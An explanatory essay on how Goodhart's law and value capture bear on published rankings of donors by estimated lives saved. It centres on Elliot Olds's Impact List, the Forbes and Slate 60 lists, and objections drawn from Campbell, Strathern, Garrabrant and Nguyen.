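# Goodhart's law and rankings of people by the good they do

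## What a ranking of altruists measures, and how measures fail

An impact ranking is a published list that orders people by the estimated good their actions or donations have done. Impact means the difference a person's action makes to how well things go, compared with what would have happened without it. People who publish these lists hope that donors will do more good by competing for higher places. The main theoretical reason to doubt that this will work is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people select on it or aim at it. The law began as a remark about monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, armies and machine learning. It applies to altruists because a ranking may change both what donors do and what everyone else thinks a good person is.

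### From moral worth to rank

Suppose a nurse opens such a list and finds a billionaire with 4,000 lives saved beside his name. She gives a tenth of her salary to charity and will never come near that figure. He must, she concludes, be a better person than she is. Between his moral worth and his place on the list stand three other things, and she has reasoned backwards through all of them:

moral worth → actual impact → estimated impact → score → rank

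Something is lost at every step. Each loss has real examples on the Impact List, a website where Elliot Olds ranks 73 mostly wealthy donors by the expected effect of their gifts.

Moral worth is the credit a person or act deserves, and on many theories it depends on motive or sacrifice as well as results. Impact leaves out motive and sacrifice, and it grows with the donor's means. In the discussion under Olds's 2026 announcement, *Introducing Impact List*, a commenter puts the price of saving a life at $5,000, a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that price, a billionaire who gives away $20 million without noticing the loss saves 4,000 people, while a nurse who gives a tenth of a $50,000 salary saves one person a year. Another commenter complained that people could get onto the list by giving 1% of their fortune or less. In response, Olds let users sort donors by the share of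 current wealth they had given, which adds a little information about sacrifice, but he kept impact as the default order.

A person's actual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had they not acted. It can only be estimated, and the estimate covers only part of it. In the version of *Introducing Impact List* that he posted on the forum LessWrong, Olds acknowledges several gaps. He counts only donations, not what people do through business or politics, and he leaves out private gifts. He does not separate a charity's average effectiveness from the effect of one more dollar, or ask whether a gift drew in other people's money or merely replaced it. Language models did most of the research on effectiveness, with some manual review.

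The "lives saved" are expected values, meaning possible benefits each multiplied by its probability, and not a count of people. By the simplest calculation, a gift that lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill eight billion people by one in a million counts as 8,000 lives saved, although it will very probably never save anyone.

To turn an estimate into a score, the publisher has to convert different kinds of benefit into one unit. Olds uses the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health, and counts 80 of them as one "life saved". A commenter objected that GiveWell credits preventing a child's death with about 37 years of healthy life and an adult's with about 30. If the site used those figures, a donor who had kept a hundred children alive would be credited with saving about 46 lives. The score also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate, so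 a score based on well-studied health programmes looks the same as one based on guesses about human extinction. Users of the site can change the time horizon, the discount rate and the assumed population growth, which can change the order of the donors.

Then the publisher sorts the scores into ranks, which don't show how far apart the scores are. One donor reported in the discussion that he stood third from the bottom with 404 lives saved, on a list whose total another commenter put at about 30 million. A rank of "seventy-first" shows neither figure, nor that 404 lives is a great many. A rank also depends on who else is on the list. Olds was reluctant to add some 70 little-known donors at once, because they would double the list's length and might make it duller to browse. Any of them who outscored a given billionaire would push him down a place, though his gifts would have done as much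 good as before.

To infer his worth from his rank, the nurse would need all the information the ranking left out, and she has almost none of it. Every useful measure leaves out information, so the omission is not a fault in itself. A ranking should be judged by what happens to the information it keeps once people start to care about their place.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy" in a paper he reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Central banks in several countries were then beginning to set monetary targets. They wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they looked for a monetary aggregate that they might be able to steer. A monetary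 aggregate is the total of some defined kind of money, such as cash plus certain bank deposits. Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country naturally chose the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relation to national income in money terms.

By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the very aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he offered a "law": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", and says he based it only on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The usual explanation, given on a page by the Cambridge scientist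 McIntyre (2000), is that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. If the authorities restrict one kind of money, business can move to another, and the old statistics no longer describe it.

Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target also want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or look away while others manipulate the figures. People who cite him often leave this out. The publisher of a ranking could face the same temptation as these authorities, since a list on which everyone's score keeps rising looks like a success.

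The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar idea, arguably earlier, from studying social programmes. In his version, quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the harder some of them will try to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor. One of Campbell's cases concerned police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Officers could make the rate inaccurate by not recording complaints. A burglar could also get a lighter sentence in a plea bargain by confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Such plea bargains damage the administration of justice, and a better statistic would not repair that damage.

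The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the best-known wording of Goodhart's law in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree. Even if nobody cheats, the more everybody expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

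In Goodhart's version a statistical regularity collapses, in Campbell's people corrupt a social process, and in Strathern's a measure stops being useful. Writers often treat these as the same problem. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a short note by alexwlchan, separates the value of a measure from the social corruption the measure causes, but it gives Strathern's sentence as Goodhart's law.

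The three would look quite different on a list of donors. Suppose that, before anyone published a list, donors who gave to highly rated charities also tended to check afterwards whether their gifts had worked. Once donors choose those charities to raise their own rank, that connection may vanish, which is Goodhart's case. If charities begin to choose their programmes, or pressure evaluators, to offer donors a lower price per life saved, then charity itself has become worse, as Campbell feared. And if every billionaire funds the top-rated charities, a high rank no longer distinguishes donors who think hard about giving from those who copy others. Strathern's sentence would then be true of the list, even though a lot of money had gone to good charities, which might be a great success for anyone who wants lives saved.

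In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) try to explain all these laws by one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. Someone has a goal and rewards or selects others by a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the money. On a list of altruists, the goal is impact, the proxy is the score, and the reward is readers' esteem.

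Their claim is more careful than the slogan. Using an imperfect proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal, but the two diverge only where nothing counteracts that pressure, and the failure is often partial. It also doesn't require bad intentions. A donor who sincerely wants to help and trusts the score will drift towards whatever causes the researchers have overrated. On this account, whether anyone should publish a ranking depends on evidence about how strong the pressure is and what counteracts it, so Goodhart's law alone cannot settle the question.

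### Four ways a proxy fails

Garrabrant proposed in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. His later paper with Manheim defines them more formally. In it, a "regulator" wants more of a goal but can see only a proxy, so it favours whatever scores highly on the proxy. The publisher and readers of a ranking are in the same position.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for high scores also selects for noise. If each score equals true impact plus a random error, the highest scores will tend to combine high impact with an error that raised the score, and so overstate true impact. The researchers probably overrated the charities of the donor in first place.

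In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Researchers may have fitted too simple a rule to the cases they had, or the world may work differently at the extremes. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 when it spends $50 million a year may be unable to do so with $10 billion, because it runs out of people it can help at that price. A ranking that credits a $10 billion gift with one life per $5,000 would then overstate the good it did.

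Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, through a causal path that bypasses the goal. Suppose a publisher notices that donors with well-documented gifts have high scores, and urges everyone to send in old receipts. Scores go up, but no one is better off, because documenting a past gift doesn't change how much good it does.

In adversarial Goodhart, people with aims of their own break the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. Olds counts money in full as soon as donors transfer it to a foundation they control, and he concedes that this probably overstates some donors' impact. A donor who cares only about reputation could therefore climb the list by moving money into his own foundation and leaving it there.

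Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial type further, and one of their subtypes, the cobra effect, fits rankings closely. The name comes from a story, possibly apocryphal, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their model, the regulator creates an incentive that adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. A ranking that works as its publisher hopes likewise adds a high place on the list to whatever the donor already wanted. If the donor wanted to do good, the addition may be harmless or useful. It causes trouble when the easiest way to raise the metric has nothing to do with the publisher's goal and the donor does not mind.

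*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional type is not a case of Goodhart's law. It takes up Garrabrant's example of height and skill at basketball. The tallest person will probably not be the best player, because height is an imperfect guide. But if taller players are better on average at every height, and none of the other three mechanisms is at work, picking players by height does not make height a worse guide. Strathern's wording requires that the measure cease to be good, and Goodhart's requires that a regularity collapse, but neither happens here. The only error is the ordinary one of selecting on imperfect information. The paper does allow that people tend to underestimate how far two closely related quantities diverge at the extremes, and that a definition based on this surprise could be sensible.

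The critic seems right about what Goodhart meant. Garrabrant calls the regressional effect by far the most benign of the four, since the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and names the adversarial effect as the main mechanism behind the original law. For a list of altruists, the difference between the two effects matters more than which one is called Goodhart's law. Selection error is present before any donor has seen the list, and would be present even if no donor ever tried to game it. Researchers can reduce it with better estimates, or correct for it if they know how noisy their scores are, but neither step stops donors from gaming the rules. An objector who shows that the leader's score is inflated has therefore not yet shown that competition corrupts giving.

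### Losing track of impact, and mistaking impact for worth

All four variants describe ways a ranking can stop tracking impact. The nurse made a different kind of mistake, taking a ranking of impact for a measure of moral worth. Readers can do this even when the ranking has no errors. When they do, the ranking becomes a moral ranking, a judgment of how good the people on it are, whatever its publisher intended.

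Better data and stricter rules would help a list that no longer tracks impact, but they would do little for the nurse. If Olds could measure every donor's impact exactly, she would have more reason to trust the number but no more reason to judge anybody's character by it. She might even be more inclined to do so, because a precise figure looks conclusive.

Both complaints turned up when Olds announced his site, sometimes together. Several commenters objected that he credits billionaires with lives saved but leaves out the harm they have done, for instance through tobacco, factory farms or addictive social networks. This complaint is about how impact is measured, and Olds accepts it as such. He hopes eventually to include all of a person's effects on the world. Another commenter thought most of the people on the list were bad people, even though they were among the best who had ever lived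 if judged by impact. Either that opinion had to change or doing good involved much more than counting lives, and the commenter leaned towards the latter. A full account of harms might move some billionaires down the list, but a reader who cares about motive would have the same difficulty with whoever ranked highest.

In reply to a related complaint, Olds said that appearing on the list does not in itself celebrate anyone. He expects many visitors to think worse of donors who gave away a small share of their wealth or paid a high price per life, and he counts on that disapproval to push them to do better. The reply is partly fair, but it fits poorly with his plan, because *Proposal*, the essay in which he first set out the idea, relies on attention to the list to raise "the status reward for giving effectively". Readers would have to admire donors for their rank without treating it as a judgment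 of their character. People already do something similar when they admire a surgeon's skill without thinking her a saint. It is unclear whether they would do so with a list headed "lives saved", and a handful of comments on a specialist forum cannot settle the question.

Goodhart's law can also apply to impact itself, when impact is used as a proxy for moral worth. If people try to become good by raising their score, impact may stop tracking moral worth. The law is not involved when readers merely misjudge billionaires, because no one is trying to raise a score.

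People take four positions on whether to publish such rankings. Supporters would publish them and use the competition they create, because they believe donors who want a higher place will move their money to where it does more good. Some opponents would refuse because even an accurate public score tends to replace the richer values of the people who chase it. Others would refuse because moral worth is not the same as impact, so a list ordered by impact gives readers a false picture of what makes someone good. A fourth group takes a middle position and would publish only under strict design. They can draw on Manheim (2020), who argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that designers of metrics in general must both bring the measure closer to the true goal and keep people from exploiting the remaining gap.

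## The case for publishing a ranking

The supporters' argument is about thirty years old and began as a complaint about the Forbes 400, Forbes magazine's yearly ranking of the richest Americans. "That list is destroying our country," Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, told the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd in 1996, in a remark that Time magazine repeated. He thought his fellow billionaires were so afraid of slipping down the list that they hoarded their money. Turner had given $200 million to charity two years earlier, and Dowd recalls in *My Ted Talk* (2026) that he sympathised with the fear of giving so much that one fell off the list. He wanted a ranking based on how much people gave instead of how much they had, with a "Heart of Gold Award" for the biggest givers and an "Ebenezer Scrooge Prize" to embarrass the stingy.

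Within weeks, the finance writer Andrew Tobias built an argument on this complaint in *Ted Turner’s Magnificent Solution* (1996). He reasoned that people who reach the Forbes 400 without inheriting their fortunes are intensely competitive, and that competitive people keep score. After the first $100 million, he argued, more money is useful mainly as a score. On a list ordered by net worth, every dollar given away lowers that score, so a man who gives half his fortune to charity hurts his own standing. Tobias thought a published list of the 400 most generous people would lead the same people to compete by giving, without any change in their character. He predicted that giving by the very rich would then double in a year or two.

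### The lists of givers

Michael Kinsley, the editor of the online magazine Slate, read Turner's remarks and started the Slate 60, a yearly ranking of the largest American charitable gifts, before the end of 1996. Fortune (1998) describes its own list, which began with the 25 most generous Americans, as a response to Turner's challenge. In October 1997 Forbes also named the ten most philanthropic people in the country. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Forbes’: New Rankings of Big Philanthropists* (1997) reports that Walter Annenberg came first, having given at least $1.2 billion over his lifetime. Turner had pledged $1 billion to United Nations charities a month earlier, according to his obituary in Fortune (2026).

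Jacob Weisberg, Slate's editor in 2007, thought that his magazine's list, the Slate 60, had raised giving. In a press statement, Slate (2007) reported that the smallest gift on the list had grown from $10 million in 1996 to $30 million in 2006, and Weisberg took this growth as a sign of the list's importance. The increase outpaced inflation, as Tobias had said it would. But the richest Americans also had much more money by 2006, and we can't observe what they would have given without the list. Two years later, Slate was more careful when it introduced its 2008 list. It observed that giving by the wealthy had risen sharply, but left open whether donors were responding to the challenge or had more altruistic intentions.

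The 2008 list shows how misleading the totals can be. The Daily Beast (2009) noted that the sum had doubled in a year, from $7.79 billion to $15.78 billion, but that $11.64 billion of it came from bequests. Living donors, the only ones who could try for a higher place the next year, gave $4.14 billion. More favorable evidence comes from the columnist Nicholas Kristof, who, in Newser's summary, credits Turner's pressure with the huge gifts later made by Bill Gates and Warren Buffett. If he is right, that is evidence that Turner's nagging and example worked, but only weak evidence that a ranking would.

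Ranking donors by dollars also ignored how much good their gifts did, a problem that more giving would not solve. The largest gift of 2008 was the $5.2 billion that Leona Helmsley left for the care of dogs. If charities could have absorbed that money at $5,000 per life saved, it would have saved about a million people, but a list ordered by dollars would have ranked her the same either way. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Doing Ted Turner One Better* complained that the Slate 60 had become a celebration of gifts to already rich universities and museums, often for buildings named after the donor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Slate’: Ranking Charity Donors* (2000) remarked that the press had been trying since 1996 to find the best way to compile such a list. Most of the attempts ranked donors by dollars.

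### Forbes adds the gifts back

Forbes eventually changed its own arithmetic. It first gave each member of the Forbes 400 a philanthropy score from one to five, which Inside Philanthropy's *Forbes’ Adjusted Rankings Reveal Swelling Fortunes, Meager Rates of Giving* describes in its third year. That score reflects the share of a fortune its owner has given away. Then, in April 2026, the magazine published a ranking it calls True Net Worth, which shows how rich billionaires would be if they had never given anything to charity:

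True Net Worth = current net worth + donated shares at today's price + cash gifts with the returns they would have earned in the market

By this formula, Forbes' *Reranking The World's Billionaires By Wealth* moves Gates from 19th in the world to 2nd, behind Elon Musk, who stays first. Gates has given away an estimated 731 million Microsoft shares, and the price has risen nearly sevenfold since the Gates Foundation began in 2000. His total rises from $108 billion to $464 billion. Buffett moves from 9th to 3rd, with $363 billion instead of $149 billion. MacKenzie Scott, who received 4% of Amazon in her divorce from Jeff Bezos and has given away more than three-quarters of it, moves from 84th to 26th.

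Randall Lane, the magazine's chief content officer, presented the ranking in a TED talk. He began with how unpopular billionaires are. In a Forbes poll, only 31% viewed them favourably, the same share as for members of Congress. He blamed this partly on inequality and partly on how little they give. According to Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* (2026), Lane said that the five richest people had donated 0.9% of their net worth, while the average American gives 2% of income. The comparison is loose, since one figure is a share of wealth and the other a share of income. Lane hopes the new ranking will offer role models and encourage people to "give while you live".

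True Net Worth answers Turner's complaint almost exactly. A donor who gives away shares gets the same score as if he had kept them, so the ranking no longer punishes giving, but it doesn't reward it either. Any encouragement to give has to come from readers who notice how much of the total somebody gave away. The score also doesn't depend on what the gifts achieved. Gates would rank much lower if Microsoft's shares had stagnated after he parted with them, even if his foundation had bought the same vaccines. Musk gets $19 billion of credit for gifts to his own foundations, though Forbes estimates that only $500 million has reached people in need.

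A gift of $1 billion therefore affects a donor's score quite differently on each list:

| List | Quantity that sets the order | Effect of giving away $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes 400 | Current net worth | Falls by $1 billion |
| True Net Worth | Net worth plus past gifts at today's value | No change |
| Slate 60 | Size of the year's gifts | Rises by $1 billion, whoever receives it |
| Impact List | Expected lives saved by gifts | Rises by 200,000 lives at $5,000 per life, or 2,000 at $500,000 |

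### From dollars to lives

The donor's choice of charity matters only in the last row, and that is the gap Olds wanted to fill. When he published *Proposal* in 2022, he knew of many rankings by amount given but none by effect. His best guess at why was that rating so many charities defensibly looked too daunting to anyone outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to find out where money does the most good. The job is in some ways harder than GiveWell's. GiveWell can stop researching a charity once it is clearly not among the best, but Olds would have to study ineffective charities closely because wealthy people give them a lot of money. He would also have to judge gifts made decades ago.

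The proposal was for a first version with between 100 and 1,000 people. Progress was slow, and in May 2025 Olds wrote that he had only started serious work on the site that month. Language models presumably made a small project more feasible. He launched the Impact List in July 2026 with 73 donors and 28 cause areas, and each cause area has its own cost to save a life. Every donor has a page of gifts, and visitors can click through to a cause to read the assumptions behind its figure. They can also change the assumptions and share a link to the resulting ranking. A calculator shows people where they would rank based on gifts they have made or are considering.

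Some readers of the 2022 proposal objected to counting only donations. One commenter expected most philanthropists to have most of their impact in their day jobs, so a list of gifts would give them the wrong incentives. A rival project, the Anti-Forbes List, has since ranked the rich by the value their companies have created for everyone except themselves (Beschizza, 2026, *Anti-Forbes list ranks wealthy by the wealth their companies generated for others*). Another commenter doubted that anyone could measure this value well. Amazon has probably brought people a lot of value compared with having no large online shop, but without Amazon, something comparable would presumably have appeared. This worry is fair and also applies to donations, but the sums donated are at least easier to trace.

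### How a place on the list might change a gift

Olds describes four ways a popular list could change what people give. It could show readers how much charities differ in effectiveness, which most people don't know. It could increase admiration for people who give well and disapproval of those who give badly. It could make donors want to outrank each other. Finally, billionaires who looked up their own rank might also read the reasoning and become committed to effective giving. He hoped this would create more donors like Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, or Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the 2026 site leaves him out under a rule that excludes the proceeds of crime.

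Some of these mechanisms are more exposed to Goodhart's law than others. A reader who switches charities after discovering that one does a hundred times as much good per dollar as another may never think about his own score, so he has no reason to exploit mistakes in the estimates. Admiration and rivalry work only if people care about rank, which gives them a reason to look for easy ways to raise their own. Olds can't simply drop admiration and rivalry, because interest in who is beating whom is a large part of what might make the list popular.

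He describes the competition as "a large continuous auction". Suppose the last of 1,000 places belongs to a man who gave $50 million to a concert hall, and the researchers credit him with saving 100 lives. Anyone who can save a life for $5,000 can take his place for a little over $500,000. To win it back he would have to give again, and he could give less if he chose a more effective cause than a concert hall. The next newcomer then has to beat whoever holds the place, so the number of lives needed to make the list keeps rising. Unlike in an ordinary auction, the losing bids have already been spent, and because they went to charity, people who never make the list may still do a great deal of good by trying.

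A place on the list would cost little at first because so many large gifts do so little good. Olds thought that hundreds of thousands of people might be able to make a list of 1,000, and he suggested a tool for working out how much each would need to give. This site's calculator does much the same thing. Matching the donor credited with saving 404 lives would cost about $2 million at $5,000 per life. The pressure to give is weaker at the top, where a donor with a long lead can stop giving for years without losing his place.

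The size of the possible gain is another reason to publish. After the launch, a commenter added up the gifts on the site and got a total of $393 billion given and about 30 million lives saved. At an average of $10,000 per life, which is twice GiveWell's figure to allow for diminishing returns, the same money would have saved about 39 million. The difference of nine million lives is only as reliable as the site's estimates, but the calculation illustrates that donors could do much more good without giving more, a point Turner and Tobias left aside.

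Supporters can argue from these points that a ranking is worth publishing even if its score is not very accurate. Rich people already compete for places on lists, and will go on doing so whether or not anyone publishes a ranking of impact. Those lists measure wealth or dollars given, which are both poor proxies for the good a person does. If Goodhart's law spoils every measure people chase, it applies to these too, since people have chased them for decades. Even a flawed impact score could easily be better than the measures already in use. If a donor moves $1 billion from a concert hall to malaria nets to overtake a rival, the motive is vain, but the nets work just as well. Olds similarly calls the wish for recognition "a common human desire" and says that harnessing it seems better than the alternative.

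The comparison with wealth lists is the best part of this argument. It would fail if an impact ranking mostly drew in people who had never competed on the Forbes 400 and were giving sensibly for their own reasons, and led them to chase a number. The argument also assumes that donors respond to public recognition by giving more or better. Testing that would take experiments, because the history of the Slate 60 is too muddled to settle it.

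### What the list might be worth

In 2022 Olds tried to put a value on success. Americans as individuals gave $324 billion to charity in 2020. He doubled this to get a rough world total of $650 billion a year, and assumed that the 1,000 largest donors give $50 billion of it. Then he supposed that a famous Impact List would cause 1% of all individual giving, and 10% of giving by the top 1,000, to become effective:

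(1% × $650 billion) + (10% × $50 billion) = $11.5 billion a year

The two amounts overlap slightly, since the top donors are individuals too, and Olds uses about $11 billion. Popular lists tend to stay popular, so he allowed ten years of influence, which makes $110 billion. He guessed that a project with about $1 million a year had between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of achieving this:

0.1% × $110 billion = $110 million
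1% × $110 billion = $1.1 billion

The project would cost around $10 million over ten years, so its expected value would be 11 to 110 times its cost. He also considered a success one-tenth as large, worth $11 billion over the decade. With a 1% chance of that success, the expected value would be $110 million, still 11 times the cost.

Olds says that nearly all the uncertainty is in the probability. He compares the difficulty to that of creating a billion-dollar startup, and has no closer precedent. The result is also an amount of money moved, and how much good that represents depends on where one draws the line between effective and ineffective giving. It is more plausible that a website could shift $110 billion to fairly good charities than to the very best ones.

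One commenter thought the estimate optimistic for two reasons. First, many other things would contribute to any growth in funding. If the money committed to effective altruism grew from $40 billion to $400 billion over ten years, and the list seemed to have played a large part, the commenter would still give it only about 10% of the credit, or $36 billion. Second, the best opportunities would get their money first, so later billions would do less good. The commenter therefore cut the $36 billion to something like $10 billion. At the same probabilities, the expected value falls to between $10 million and $100 million, and the bottom of that range only just covers the cost. The commenter still thought the project worth funding if a good team could be found.

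Olds disputed the 10%. He replied that if the list had moved $110 billion, he wouldn't be surprised to find the movement with only $400 billion in all, or even $200 billion, which would make the list's share more than a quarter, or more than half. The two seem to have been answering different questions. The commenter imagined a boom in effective giving and asked how much of it the list had caused. Olds had defined success as the list itself moving the money, so other causes of a boom don't reduce the $110 billion. They can only make it less likely that the list would move that much, so the disagreement is about that probability, which is a guess.

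He accepted that diminishing returns were a legitimate objection in general but was unsure how large the discount should be, which depends on whether good causes could absorb another $110 billion in a decade. He thought this more plausible for people who prioritize preventing human extinction than for those who expect global health to remain the best cause. The discussion also raised reasons for a higher estimate. Backers could stop after a year if the project was going badly, having spent far less than $10 million, and a single convert might become the movement's largest donor.

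By 2026 Olds sounded less hopeful that the list would become popular, but just as willing to try. In the discussion after the launch he put the chance of widespread adoption at under 1%, with a question mark, and called it "worth a shot". In his earlier calculation, the list had to become popular and then redirect a tenth of what the largest donors give. If becoming popular alone has less than a 1% chance, the top of the 2022 range is too high. He added that without widespread adoption, rich people would have little reason to care about their rank, although one of them might still come across the site and rethink where the money goes.

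Another commenter on the launch explained why adoption might be so hard. Forbes can publish a rich list because people roughly agree on money, but visitors to the Impact List have to learn a set of assumptions and a ranking at the same time. Olds had noted a related difficulty in 2022, that the more freely visitors can rearrange the list to suit their own values, the less there is one widely known order that a billionaire might want to top. He expected good default settings to solve most of this.

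The calculation leaves out any chance that a popular list would do harm. To show how powerful lists can be, Olds cites the US News rankings of American colleges, which have "a huge effect" on higher education there. But colleges regularly try to climb them in ways that don't improve what they offer students, and he thinks the overall effect seems negative. US News has the near-monopoly on attention that Olds would like for the Impact List, and that attention makes its rankings worth gaming. If a famous list of donors were as likely to make giving worse as to make it better, and by the same amount, its expected value would be zero, however likely it was to become famous.

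## The objection that a score replaces the values behind it

A famous list could also do harm without anybody gaming it. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, worries that a score can replace the values of people who adopt it as their goal. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes a relative who planned a long European holiday of museums, operas and dinners with two old friends. The friends wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but they had a clear number for steps and nothing comparable for the other two.

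He calls this value capture and defines it by three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. She is in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit and usually simplified version of some value. She then lets that version, unmodified, dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. The last condition is demanding enough to exclude someone who counts steps to get healthier but checks every few months whether she feels better, because she would drop the target if it wasn't helping.

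People can replace a value they already hold with a metric, or adopt a metric to avoid the slow work of forming a value. They may not notice themselves doing either. Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases in which a person describes her values as she always did but uses the metric whenever she judges how well she is doing. For example, an academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth but judge each of her articles by its citations.

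A score can replace the values behind it even when no reward is attached. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the United Nations' Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report with it and warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, although they gained nothing concrete by doing so. Olds also publishes the assumptions behind his figures, but judging by the history of the index, many readers will probably remember only the ranking.

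### Why an accurate score could still do harm

Nguyen thinks that even a better measure of a good life than step counts could do harm. He relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people arrive at good aims, which Millgram calls practical induction. People live with an aim for a while, notice whether they are absorbed or bored, happy or miserable, and adjust it. Nguyen did this with rock climbing. He was miserable when he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty, so he began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home happy. Climbing ever harder routes was the wrong aim for him, though nothing in his story suggests that the scale was inaccurate.

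Somebody who adopts an institution's metric skips this adjustment. She can't easily make it later, because the institution needs everyone to apply the metric the same way. Nguyen illustrates this with a case from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only people who knew the area could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres without knowing the soil, but he can't tell from the total how many families the land can feed.

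A count of lives saved, like a measurement of land in acres, makes different things comparable by leaving out detail. Readers can compare a gift of malaria nets with a grant for pandemic research because the count omits who the people are, what they wanted, and what the donor knows about them.

Nguyen describes value capture as a trade-off in which people gain motivation and clarity but lose the fit between their values and their lives, even if they consented to everything. He doesn't claim that it is always wrong, and he is undecided about whether people also lose autonomy.

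The argument is weaker for altruism than for climbing. Nguyen judges a value largely by how well things go for the person or group that holds it. But a donor's aims should mostly suit the people he is trying to help, and a child with malaria doesn't benefit from the donor finding his giving absorbing. The feedback that Millgram describes could even mislead the donor. If he adjusts his aims to what he finds rewarding, he will drift towards funding a hospital ward in his home town, because he hears from its grateful patients but never from the family of a child abroad who avoided malaria because of a bed net he paid for.

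Nguyen does think precise shared targets can be worth their drawbacks when people have to act together on a large scale, as in cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He recommends "value federalism", in which people share some values with millions of others and work out the rest in small communities or alone. Saving strangers' lives seems closer to vaccination than to climbing. A podcast episode about his later book, 99% Invisible's *The Score*, makes the similar point that everyone counts deaths the same way, but there is no agreed way to count mental health. The Impact List's expected values are less reliable than a count of deaths.

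A narrower argument about knowledge still holds. People close to a problem often know things that researchers working at a distance had to leave out. A donor who consults only the score will stop using what he knows, and the people he wants to help may be worse off.

### Scores that people can put down

Nguyen's book *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* came out in January 2026. Its central question is why scoring systems bring "so much joy and fun in games" yet "drain the life out of everything" in official rankings, as quoted in the University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026). As a young philosopher, Nguyen himself learned to judge his work by whether highly ranked journals published it. Nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked as if they mattered, and he became so bored with his own writing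 that he nearly left the profession.

He answers that players control the score in a game. In what he calls striving play, people temporarily adopt the wish to win because they want the struggle. A player can scheme against her friends for an evening without anyone taking it personally, because the points are worthless outside the game. If the game was dull, she never has to play it again. Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker writes, in a review quoted by the book's publisher, Penguin Random House, that games can teach "the distinction between goals and purposes". A player's goal is to win, but her purpose may be to have a good evening, which she can do even if she loses.

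An employee can't treat a performance target like this, because she may be fired if she ignores it. A billionaire who ignores the Impact List won't lose his livelihood, so in that respect he is more like a player. But he never agreed to be ranked, and he can't leave the list. Even if he stops visiting the site, his children, his rivals and any journalist can still look him up.

The points also stand for something outside the contest, such as 4,000 lives, so a donor can't decently dismiss them the way a chess player can dismiss a loss as only a game. If he wants to stop thinking about his score, he may therefore feel that he is ceasing to care whether people die, and others may accuse him of it. He also can't treat the contest as striving play without reversing his goal and his purpose, because he would then be saving lives for the sake of an interesting struggle.

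Someone who enters her own gifts in the site's calculator has more freedom, because she chose to do it, nobody else sees the result, and she can close the page.

### A donor and a reader

Suppose a man sells his company and gives $3 million to a clinic that repairs childbirth injuries in the Ethiopian town where his wife grew up. He knows the surgeon and remembers several of the patients by name. Then he finds himself in a ranking that credits his gift with saving 150 lives, at $20,000 each. Spent on malaria nets, at $5,000 per life, the same money would have saved 600. The difference upsets him because he cares about people, and he gives his next $3 million to buy nets. Nothing has gone wrong so far, because he has learned that he can help more people than he realised and has acted on it.

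The next year he opens the site to find out how he did. Application capture has occurred, because he would still say, sincerely, that he gives to help, but he now judges whether it was a good year by the figure. The surgeon writes to ask for $50,000 to find out why some women never come back for their check-ups. The donor would once have wanted to know, but now he works out that the study would barely change his total and doesn't reply.

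Later he has to choose between two programmes. He suspects from his own visits that the first is better, but he funds the second because it has a lower published cost per life and would move him up the ranking, above a man he knows. When he comes across a study that casts doubt on the second programme, he thinks first of his rank and hopes the people who run the ranking won't see the study.

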